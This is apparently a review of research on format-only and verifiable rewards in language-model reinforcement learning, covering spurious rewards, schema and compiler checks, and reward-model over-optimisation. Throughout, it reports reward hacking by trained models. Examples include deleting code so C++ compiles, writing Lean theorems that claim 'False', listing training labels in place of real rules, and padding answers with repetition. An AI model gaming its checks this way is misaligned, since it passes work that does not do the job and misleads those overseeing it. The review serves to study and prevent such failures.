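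Even the successful version left some room for reward hacking. In one response, the model solved an equation about dog walkers, got zero, which the problem ruled out, and then solved the same equation repeatedly. Such repetition earns a length reward without helping the model find the answer.

### Gains from rewards with no useful information

A format reward at least favours answers that a program can read. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also improve with rewards that should have taught it nothing. They trained the model without a KL penalty and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

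| Reward | Gain after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | +29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| The response contains a non-empty box | +13.8 |

The format reward had the smallest gain, even though it carries more information than a coin flip. At step 150 the format-trained model had scored 71.4%, a gain of 22 points, but it lost about eight of those points over the next 150 steps. This rise and fall fits the pattern of over-optimisation, but the figures are not fully comparable because the step-300 gain comes from a smoothed curve.

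Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code and then predicting its output, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses in words alone.

After 150 steps of format training, 93% of responses contained code. The model had switched from words to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on those rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. These problems account for 83 of the 110 correct answers it gained overall.

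The link with code could be a coincidence, so Shao and colleagues also directly changed the model's habit of writing code. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's accuracy by 15.0 points. When they rewarded a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python, the format reward stopped improving the model. The habit is therefore a likely cause of the gain, at least for this model. Code cannot be the only cause, because a reward for avoiding repetition also helped, as did training on correct answers with Python barred.

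### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that some of the improvement was possible without training. They compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with standard evaluations of the same models, and found that most of the papers had reported scores that were too low. Better prompts, settings and answer extraction can raise those scores without changing the model.

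Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper with the same title, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Compared with that higher score, the format-trained model is seven points better after 150 steps but about one point worse after 300. Most of the reported gain disappears, though perhaps not all.

Shao and colleagues' prompt tests support the objection. When they put meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem, the untrained model scored 68.8%, 19 points higher than without it. The share of responses with a readable answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so readability cannot explain the whole gain. The Latin seems to have changed how the model approached the problems. A similar gain after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model mathematics.

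### Clipping, memorised problems and chance

Elicitation describes what changed in the model but not why, since a random reward should not favour any way of answering over another. Shao and colleagues found a possible cause in GRPO's clipping rule. With their settings, an update ignores further increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 never can, because 1.2 times 0.85 is more than 1.

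Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it. But clipping cancels some of the increases for rare tokens and none for very common ones. Over many updates, the model writes more of what it already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to write Python more often, which happened to improve its accuracy.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy on average, although a few runs still did well. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they make clipping their main explanation and add that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

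Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that it does not provide a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model more certain of its usual answers, which can help or hurt. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model.

The dispute matters less for format rewards, which favour some responses over others even without clipping. Xin and colleagues turned clipping off for one run with the format and length reward, and the model still averaged 55.0, so clipping is not necessary for that gain.

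Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 models had memorised parts of MATH-500. If so, even a random reward might bring out memorised answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random and wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the format.

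*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the switch to memorised answers in particular layers of the model. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question whose answer merely became readable would also meet that definition, so the test partly assumes its conclusion.

Memorisation cannot explain gains on problems the model had never seen. Xin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets that *Reasoning or Memorization?* treats as uncontaminated, including AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. The model's average score rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward and to 16.3 with a reward for correct answers. Shao and colleagues found much smaller effects on AIME 2025, where their substitutes for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorised problems may therefore have inflated the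 MATH-500 results, but format training also seems to help with new problems.

Finally, some of the gains may be due to chance. Random updates change how a model answers, and a better way of answering may be close enough to its current one for some runs to reach it by accident. This idea, sometimes called reachability, predicts that identical set-ups will give very different results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found this when it trained an OLMo-2 model on GSM8K-style problems with random rewards. Of 32 runs that differed only in their random seed, 3 gained more than ten points and 15 ended with an accuracy of 5% or less.

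Training could raise accuracy even without real problems. When random tokens replaced the questions inside the same prompt template, 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points and 8 collapsed. One run rose from 19.0% at step 100 to 68.5% at step 500. Two of the high-scoring runs used the required format in 89.0% and 14.5% of their responses, so following the format does not explain their high scores. These results are consistent with reachability but do not prove it.

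### What may have gone wrong in the small model

The GSM8K collapse comes from a single run, so the variation between seeds is a reason to be careful with it. That run's rewards were not random, but a run with another seed might have ended differently.

The tagged responses themselves must have become much worse during the collapse, because selection alone would have barely changed accuracy. At the start of the run that rewarded only correct answers inside the tags, about 24% of the same model's tagged responses were correct. Producing more of those responses would have left accuracy near its starting value of 22.8%, but accuracy fell to 2.5%.

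Learning to use the tags was not harmful in itself. By the end of the other run, the model used the tags far more often, and about 30% of its tagged answers were correct. A reward that combined format with correctness also avoided the collapse.

The write-up gives only scores for the format-only run, so we have to infer what the model wrote. The simplest guess is that it stopped working through the problems and put any number between the tags. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes this behavior in a model that answers questions about videos. With a large format reward, the model learned to answer without examining the video further, because even a random guess earned the format reward, while each extra action risked a formatting error. A long solution carries a similar risk on GSM8K, since it can hit the 512-token limit before the closing tag.

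Skipping the working may not be enough to explain an accuracy of 2.5%. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), the base version of the same model scored 33.1% on GSM8K when asked to answer directly. The set-up was different, but the result suggests that when a small model attempts to answer directly, it is right far more than 2.5% of the time.

The model may instead have copied the 42 from the prompt, much as Guo and colleagues' models copied placeholders, or settled on some other fixed response. A measurement error is also possible, because the accuracy score used the last number in the response and would miss a correct answer followed by other numbers.

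### The conditions that decide the outcome

The best-tested factor in whether accuracy rises or falls is what the passing responses have in common apart from their format. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model trained on example answers, wrote Python in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its responses in words. Rewarding it only for giving a boxed answer lowered its accuracy. When Shao and colleagues also required that the response contain no Python, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points instead, although the reward still checked only format. The same requirement removed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain, because writing code was helping that model.

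Researchers have also tested whether the model needs some ability to begin with, but only by comparing models that differ in other ways too. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards helped Qwen models and mostly failed with Llama and OLMo. Results can also vary by task for a single model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle, and relates this to how well the model and the task already match. Xin and colleagues also expect little gain from a weak base model.

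An early gain does not require a KL penalty, since Shao and colleagues used none and Xin and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. A stronger penalty might prevent a later decline like the one between steps 150 and 300, but neither group tested this with a format-only reward.

The starting pass rate may also affect whether accuracy rises or collapses, though this is more speculative. If each response had an 87.3% chance of passing, all eight in a group would pass about a third of the time, and such a group would not change the model. At 43.8%, this would happen about once in 740 groups. Training therefore pushed the small model much harder towards the tags, and gave it more chances to find a shortcut before the reward stopped changing it. This calculation ignores differences between problems, and no experiment has varied the starting pass rate while holding the model fixed.

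Model size is also untested as a cause of the collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved almost as much as the 7B model, so being small is not enough to cause a collapse. But unlike the 0.5B model, it had specialised in mathematics. A model trained on many worked solutions may rarely guess an answer without showing any working, so GRPO would seldom have such a guess to reinforce. Repeating the GSM8K run with several seeds, on both general and mathematics-specialised models, and recording how often the responses contain any working would test this.

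## Training on schemas and compilers: structured data and code

A schema or a compiler tests much more of a response than a check for answer tags does, because one wrong bracket or field name can make the whole response fail. Training on these checks left content almost unchanged in some experiments and destroyed it in others.

### ReFF and the claim of intact content

In December 2024, Yao and colleagues published ReFF, a training method that seemed to improve format with almost no loss of content quality. Later papers repeat this claim. For example, *FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) describes ReFF as improving structure "without sacrificing content quality".

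Yao and colleagues first built FormatBench, a collection of ten tasks with 24,483 test examples and a format checker for each task. They then trained Llama 3 8B on four of the tasks:

- inserting line breaks into a transcript to make captions
- putting tags around the names of people, places and organisations
- translating German into English with set translations for technical terms
- writing chemical procedures in XDL

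Training uses PPO, with the checker's 1 or −1 as the reward. The weight of the KL penalty starts at 0.05, then rises or falls during training to keep the divergence near 6.

| Trained on | Captions: compliance | Captions: F1 | Names: compliance | Names: F1 | Translation: compliance | Translation: BLEU | XDL: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6 | 47.3 | 84.8 | 88.3 | 52.3 | 32.2 | 13.3 |
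| That task alone | 95.0 | 46.4 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 98.2 | 31.0 | 52.6 |
| All four tasks | 100.0 | 40.9 | 99.7 | 93.1 | 97.2 | 35.3 | 14.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the caption result from the second row, where compliance rose by 73 points and F1 fell by only 0.9. F1 measures how well the model's breaks match those in the original subtitles. In the third row, compliance reached 100% but F1 fell by 6.4 points, about 14% of its starting value. A model trained on a separate set of queries also ended with an F1 of 40.9, so the larger loss was not limited to one run.

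Too many breaks could explain the loss. The checker limits the length of each line, but it would accept a break after every word. Short lines are the safest way to meet the limit, but they add breaks that the original subtitles don't have. Yao and colleagues don't report how many breaks the models inserted, so this explanation is a guess.

The KL penalty probably allowed such a change. If every caption query had a 21.6% chance of passing before training, removing all the failing responses would take a divergence of only $-\log 0.216 \approx 1.5$. The figure would be higher if some queries were much harder than others, but a target of 6 still seems high enough for the passing captions to change too.

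### What the other scores measured

The scores for tagging names and for translation rose when the model trained on all four tasks, but both scores partly measure the same thing as the format check. Yao and colleagues compute F1 for names by treating the response and the reference as bags of words. If each bag holds the whole sentence, a response earns credit for copying ordinary words correctly, which the format check also requires. This is consistent with Falcon-7B-Instruct's results before this training, when it had an F1 of 80.7 despite passing the format check only 26.0% of the time. Some of the F1 gain from 88.3 to 93.1 may therefore be an improvement in format compliance that the format check already measures.

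For translation, the checker tests for part of the correct answer. It might require "rash" for the German "Exanthem", and a translation that uses the required term is also likely to score higher on BLEU, which counts the sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with the reference. But compliance cannot fully explain the BLEU scores. The model trained only on translation passed the checker slightly more often than the one trained on all four tasks, yet it scored 4.3 BLEU points lower.

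Labelled examples improved the captions far more than the checker did. Fine-tuning on the examples raised F1 from 47.3 to 63.6 and compliance to 38.2%. Adding format training then raised compliance to 75.5% but lowered F1 to 61.6. The abstract credits ReFF combined with labelled data for the overall rise from 47.3 to 61.6, which is accurate but leaves out the two-point drop during format training.

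ReFF protected content better than having the untrained model reflect on the checker's error messages and revise its translations. When Yao and colleagues tried this, compliance rose to 69.2% but BLEU fell from 32.2 to 13.7.

For these three tasks, the claim roughly holds when the model trains on one task at a time, with losses of at most 1.2 points. It fails for captions when the model trains on all four tasks. The paper gives no content score for the fourth task, XDL, but the published example shows a much worse failure.

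### Chemistry programs that ignore the chemistry

An XDL file describes a chemical synthesis for laboratory robots, declaring the hardware and reagents and then listing the steps. Training on XDL alone raised the share of programs that compiled from 13.3% to 52.6%, but it also produced the irrelevant programs mentioned earlier. The model wrote one of them when the prompt described treating a compound with diazomethane for an hour at 0 °C, removing the solvent and purifying what was left.

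Yao and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning a loss of variety. The size of the failure is unknown because they did not score the content of the XDL programs. The dataset has no reference answers, XDL is too specialised for a language model to judge, and expert grading was impractical with 19 models and 660 prompts.

Even among untrained models, high compliance on XDL was a poor indicator of capability. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the lowest average compliance of the ten untrained models on FormatBench, but the highest on XDL, at 54.5%. GPT-3.5 had the highest average but scored only 5.5% on XDL. A weaker model may comply more often because it writes something simple that compiles, while a more capable one attempts the whole procedure and makes a mistake somewhere.

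### When compiling is the whole reward

Later experiments with compilers did measure content, and some found that it collapsed almost completely. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to repair C++ programs that would not compile. A larger language model judged whether each repair resolved the error and kept the program's original function.

| Reward | Programs that compile | Genuine fixes |
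|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Compiling and the judge's verdict | 81.9% | 70.8% |

The model had learned to delete the code that caused the error. Such deletions accounted for 96% of its successful compilations.

If every genuine fix compiled, then $49.9/63.9 = 78\%$ of the compiling programs were genuine fixes before training. If training had only selected for more programs like those, until 97% compiled, genuine fixes would have risen from 49.9% to about 76% of all programs. They fell to 0.9%, so training must have changed which compiling programs the model wrote. The instruction-following runs showed a much smaller shift of the same kind, with answers getting worse even on prompts the model had already passed.

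Errors by the judge cannot account for a change this large, because the same judge accepted half of the untrained model's repairs and almost none of the trained model's. The categories are fuzzy, though. On 100 repairs, the judge's agreement with the experts' consensus had an F1 score of 0.602, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.592).

The model probably learned to delete code because deletion is easy and works on nearly every program, while a real fix depends on the particular error. Sun and colleagues used a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001.

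A still simpler shortcut appeared in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to translate mathematical statements from English into Lean. The translations have the word "sorry" where a proof would go, which Lean accepts. When the reward checked only whether Lean accepted the syntax, every output passed and none matched the original problem. The model wrote the same simple statement each time. For a problem about complex functions, it wrote a theorem whose entire claim was "False", followed by "sorry".

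This run had no KL penalty, but the gap between syntax and meaning also arises without this kind of training. *ReForm (2025)* reports that existing models for the same task readily write Lean that compiles but often get the meaning wrong.

Adding a second automatic check does not necessarily help. In *BoT-GRPO (2026)*, a model wrote web applications and received rewards from a compiler and a linter, a program that flags likely errors and poor style without running the code. About 74% of the applications compiled, but they displayed a blank page. One application, meant to help plan crop rotation, had a heading and a few input boxes, after which the code became repeated, meaningless words.

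A compile-only reward can also fail without the model learning a stable way to exploit it. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair (2026)*, the compile rate rose early and then declined, even though training rewarded it. The share of repairs that both compiled and behaved correctly stayed level or slipped.

### Code that survived a format reward

Not every reward based on form ruins code. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained diffusion language models, which write a program by filling in masked text over several rounds instead of producing it from left to right. They compared rewards for form with a reward for passing unit tests. These are the results for a model called DiffuCoder:

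| Reward | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| The program passes tests | 53.9 | 14.9 |
| The response contains code that a program can extract | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| The code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 |
| The linter's score | 67.1 | 15.5 |

Both benchmarks run the finished programs on tests, and LiveCodeBench is harder. A problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass. The model rewarded for code that parses scored half as high on LiveCodeBench as the model rewarded for passing tests, but the model trained with the linter reward did slightly better than the one trained with the test reward. The test reward gave the model little to learn from because most sampled programs failed and received almost no reward.

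The ranking changed with a second model, Dream-Coder. On LiveCodeBench it scored 3.6 with the test reward, 4.0 with the linter and 7.7 with the parsing check, so no single reward was reliably best. The comparison shows that a reward for form can do better than a reward for correctness when correct answers are rare. It doesn't show that rewarding form improved the models, because it has no scores from before this training.

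The result for extractable code may mostly reflect a lack of training. Ouyang and colleagues report that this reward quickly approached its maximum, which left the model little to learn from. The linter score, by contrast, partly reflects content. Besides poor style, the linter checks for undefined names and unreachable code, which often make a program fail.

### Rewarding valid JSON

A model may almost never satisfy a JSON schema, a problem that does not arise with simple tags. Suppose an object has 100 elements and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently. The whole object is then valid only about 5% of the time, and two thirds of groups of eight responses contain no valid object. With a reward of 1 or 0, the model learns nothing from those groups.

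In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 real schemas, nested to an average depth of nearly 17 levels. Their validator gives partial credit by computing the share of output tokens that are correct. If the text does not parse, the validator splits it at the error and checks the rest, so one missing comma does not cancel the reward for everything else.

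In a short run with Llama 3.2 3B, validity rose from 28.5% to 31.2% with a pass-or-fail reward and to 35.6% with the finer validator. Letting the model write comments about the structure as it produced the JSON raised it more, to 44.9%. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs (2026)* uses a simpler form of partial credit, giving 0.5 for valid JSON that lacks a required key or has a value of the wrong type.

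Partial credit can also create a shortcut. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference (2026)* describes a staged reward that gave some credit to programs that built successfully but failed verification, and the model learned to optimize for successful builds.

Lu and colleagues tested whether their training harmed reasoning by having the models answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions in JSON. They also compared this training with supervised fine-tuning on examples.

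| Model | Valid JSON | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 85.0 |
| after fine-tuning | 60.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 84.6 |
| after reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 70.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5 | 81.0 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 79.3 |
| after fine-tuning | 56.5 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.5 | 78.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 84.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 78.2 |

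Reinforcement learning more than doubled validity in both models and had mixed effects on accuracy. The 8B model lost five points on GSM8K and the 3B model gained three. The MATH-500 results warrant caution because the untrained 8B model scored 85.6, more than twice GPT-4o's 41.4. Some of the gains may also come from parsing, since Lu and colleagues suggest that practice with special characters reduced the number of unreadable answers.

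A learned reward model also contributed to the score, so this is not a clean test of a format-only reward. The main training tasks cannot reveal much about content, because they mostly ask for any data that fits the schema. A few fields have prescribed contents, but most have no right or wrong value.

The results on tool calls are more informative, since a call can be valid but still wrong. The 8B model's overall score on a tool-call benchmark rose from 24.1 to 70.1, and the 3B model's rose from 35.7 to 57.0. But on cases where none of the available tools was relevant, the 3B model's score fell from 73.3 to 45.0. It had apparently learned to produce calls without learning when not to make one. The earlier score partly overstated its ability to recognize these cases, though, because a model that struggles to write a valid call will rarely make an unwanted one.

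### Valid fields with wrong values

None of the JSON studies here trained a model only on schema validity and measured the accuracy of its field values before and after. *RL-Struct (2025)* reports 85.4% "structural accuracy" on mathematics problems answered in JSON, but this is the share of valid JSON, not of correct answers. *SO-Bench (2025)* measured field values and found a small gain, but its reward also scored those values.

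Agarwal and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching the correct values. After a further stage of fine-tuning, their model filled 62.4% of fields correctly on average, compared with 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They do not report how well the same model did before training, so even the effect of their combined method is uncertain.

Models can produce valid structured output that contains wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from text into JSON. GPT-5.4, which ranked first, produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right and 46.9% of its responses were right in every field. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American". The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own model is among those tested.

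Longer sources made the gap wider. The best model got 83.0% of the values right on short passages, but only 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

One of the 21 models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, had trained partly on the schema-only summary tasks described earlier. It produced valid output 98.7% of the time and got 74.7% of values right, compared with 94.3% and 77.8% for Gemma-4-31B. Invalid output gets no credit for its values, so accuracy among valid responses was roughly $74.7/98.7 = 76\%$ for Nemotron and $77.8/94.3 = 83\%$ for Gemma.

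That is weak evidence about the effect of a schema-only reward, although it looks like the pattern such a reward might produce. Schema tasks were a small part of Nemotron's training, and the models differ in many other ways. Qwen3-30B scored almost the same as Nemotron, with 98.3% valid output and 75.3% of values right.

### Markdown

Markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and tables, is harder to check than JSON, because a document can be well formed and still badly organised. For FMBench, Wang and colleagues gave models a document and a description of the required layout. The models had to apply the layout without changing the document's content or order.

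Their reward gives equal weight to a semantic score and a structural score, so this is not format-only training. For the structural score, a language model summarises both the output and the reference document, and the score measures how similar the two summaries are. This is not a format check, so a broken table could score well if it did not change the summary.

GRPO alone had almost no effect. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, neither score changed by more than 0.0014 from starting values that were all above 0.93. Fine-tuning on examples raised the semantic score by 0.009 to 0.030. When GRPO followed the fine-tuning, the semantic score fell in three of the four models, by up to 0.012, and rose slightly in the largest.

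Three models lost a little meaning in that last stage and gained practically no structure, as the structural score changed by at most 0.0008. This is weak evidence for the "inherent trade-off" between meaning and structure that Wang and colleagues infer.

### Why extraction may leave less room for an empty answer

In ReFF, the tasks that kept their content have checkers that compare the response with the input. The caption checker removes the inserted breaks and tests whether the remaining text matches the transcript. The name-tagging checker does the same with tags. A one-word reply would fail both checks, and a response that passes can be wrong only in where it puts the breaks or tags. The translation checker is looser, but it requires particular terms from the source.

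A compiler can accept a C++ program with half its code missing, or an XDL file for the wrong experiment, because it does not compare the output with the request. Similarly, open-ended writing can meet a required word count or obey a ban on commas whatever its subject.

Checking the output against the input still leaves some shortcuts. A sentence copied without any tags would pass the name-tagging check, although it identifies nobody. The model in ReFF does not seem to have used this shortcut, perhaps because it already tagged names in most sentences and 84.8% of its responses passed, so training put little pressure on it to find another way to pass. The XDL model started at 13.3%, so a simple program that compiled would have stood out much more from its other outputs, most of which failed.

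Extraction into JSON has less protection than caption writing, because a schema normally tests a value's type, not its source. If an invoice schema requires a supplier's name as text and a total as a number, an empty name and a total of zero would pass unless the schema also sets a minimum length and amount. Free-text fields are even less protected. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery (2026)* adds a language model as a judge because its schema rewards give generic filler the same score as text based on the prompt.

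The model's existing behavior may protect JSON extraction in practice. If a model nearly always copies the supplier's name from the invoice, the sampled responses will rarely include an empty field for training to reinforce. This protection would be weakest on long or difficult documents, where the model already leaves fields blank or guesses. In such documents, a blank field is also less likely to introduce a formatting error than a long passage full of quotation marks.

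## Over-optimisation of other verifiable signals

Over-optimisation also affects rewards that check much more than format, and researchers first measured it on rewards that were not programs at all.

### The rise and fall with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied learned reward models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then trained a policy against one of these smaller models.

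As the policy moved away from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A KL penalty acted like early stopping: it kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

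The same formula fits methods that have no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

Noise in the reward cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Training then favours some responses that score well only because of noise, and each extra point of measured reward brings only $\text{Var}(X)/(\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z))$ points of true reward. With equal variances, that is half a point, so the true reward rises more slowly than the measured reward but does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, on which the model can miss features that matter. They did not test this explanation separately.

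### Why an exact checker can have the same problem

A deterministic program seemed to avoid this problem because it gives the same response the same score every time and has no learned weights that could produce a wrong score for unusual text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

That holds for the property the program tests, but an exact test of one property doesn't measure the others, so the error there is in the checker's coverage.

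*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a user who values several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a reward that includes only some of them. It proves that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

This result requires competition for resources. Unlike a ban on repeated words, tags around a finished answer hardly compete with its content, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that rewarding tags will damage the answer.

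### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested an exact checker with a gap in its coverage. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must state a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many different rules can be right, so the checker tests only whether the rule gives every train its correct label.

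A model can pass without finding any rule by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on. Some answers contained such a list in a form that looked like a rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, car 10_1, or another car from a list of names.

Helff and colleagues separated such lists from real rules by checking every answer a second time, with all the trains and cars renamed but their colours and other attributes unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

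The benchmark has 250 tasks in each of four tiers of difficulty. These are results for the hardest tier:

| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

The original checker would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% and the much stronger GPT-5 at about 50%. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts but also more real rules.

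None of the models without RLVR took a shortcut in any tier. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which ones had RLVR. Two Olmo 3 models with RLVR also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts across all 1,000 tasks.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and one by the renamed check. With the original checker, the rewarded score and the score for real rules rose together until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept climbing while the score for real rules levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

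Both checkers are deterministic programs, so noise cannot account for the difference. But the experiment has only one run of each kind. The true score also stalled rather than fell, which is milder than the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves or the loss of quality in the instruction-following runs.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that most of the apparent disagreement about the danger of checker errors disappears once the errors are sorted by kind. A checker can accept a bad response or reject a good one. These errors can be random, or they can depend systematically on some property of the response. A wrongful acceptance is exploitable if the model can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

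| Error | Usual effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in either direction | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | Rewards flipped by chance |
| Systematic rejection | Slower learning while the model finds a way round it | A checker rejects answers in English, and the model switches to Chinese |
| Systematic acceptance that the model cannot readily trigger | Little effect or a gradual loss | A weak test suite misses a particular bug |
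| Exploitable acceptance | A plateau or a collapse | A checker accepts a list of labels as a rule |

For random errors, the strength of the learning signal depends on

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

Theory predicts that a model learns when $J$ is positive and collapses when $J$ is negative. The earlier answer-tag example shows why this number is not enough for a format check. In that example, 87.5% of correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones had tags, so $J$ was 0.625 and the tags were a fairly good sign of correctness. Once training has taught the model to tag everything, both rates are 100% and $J$ is zero. The same checker then gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

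In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately exploitable checker. It accepted every correct answer and also any response containing a chosen word, which is in effect a format check. In figures that Gupta and Joshi quote, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

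When rewarded for using the word "Certainly", the models opened with it and then worked through the sum as usual. Almost every response soon earned the reward, which left too little signal for further improvement. When the rewarded word was "python", they wrote code, invented its output and gave that as the answer.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded pattern appears before training and whether responses containing it are better or worse than average. Common patterns led to collapse when they went with bad answers and usually to a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare patterns that went with bad answers tended to die out. The explanation also fits the mathematics runs, where writing Python helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and hurt an OLMo model that was poor at it.

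The checker's overall error rate predicted the final results poorly. In one test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting only answers that erred on one side halved the range of accepted errors but made the final results worse, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Gupta and Joshi name two further influences: what the model can already produce, and the training conditions, including the length of training, the KL penalty and how easily the model can earn reward without hacking. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

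### When gaps in coverage do little harm

An incomplete checker does not always damage a model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks with either the original tests (about 3 per task) or a larger set (about 105). Both conditions used the same model, tasks and random seeds, with no KL penalty.

The small test suites inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. About half of the programs that only the small suites accepted were wrong, so the checker had gaps. However, wrong programs that passed were present from the start and did not become more common over 400 steps, so the model did not learn to exploit those gaps.

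One possible reason is that each test suite missed different bugs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, which kept the checker's error rate constant.

After GRPO training, wrong answers fell by about 10 percentage points as a share of rewarded answers when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, but rose by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. Training raises an answer's probability on problems where it is accepted and lowers it where it is rejected, because there it scores below the group's average. These changes affect other problems only through shared weights. When each problem had its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether the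 problems shared a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for Zhang's result but have not tested it on a full-sized language model. It would also help explain why format checks are risky. Buggy code that passes one task's tests usually fails the next task's, but the reply "China" satisfies a ban on commas, a ban on repeated words and any maximum length, whatever the request. A minimum length would discourage such replies.

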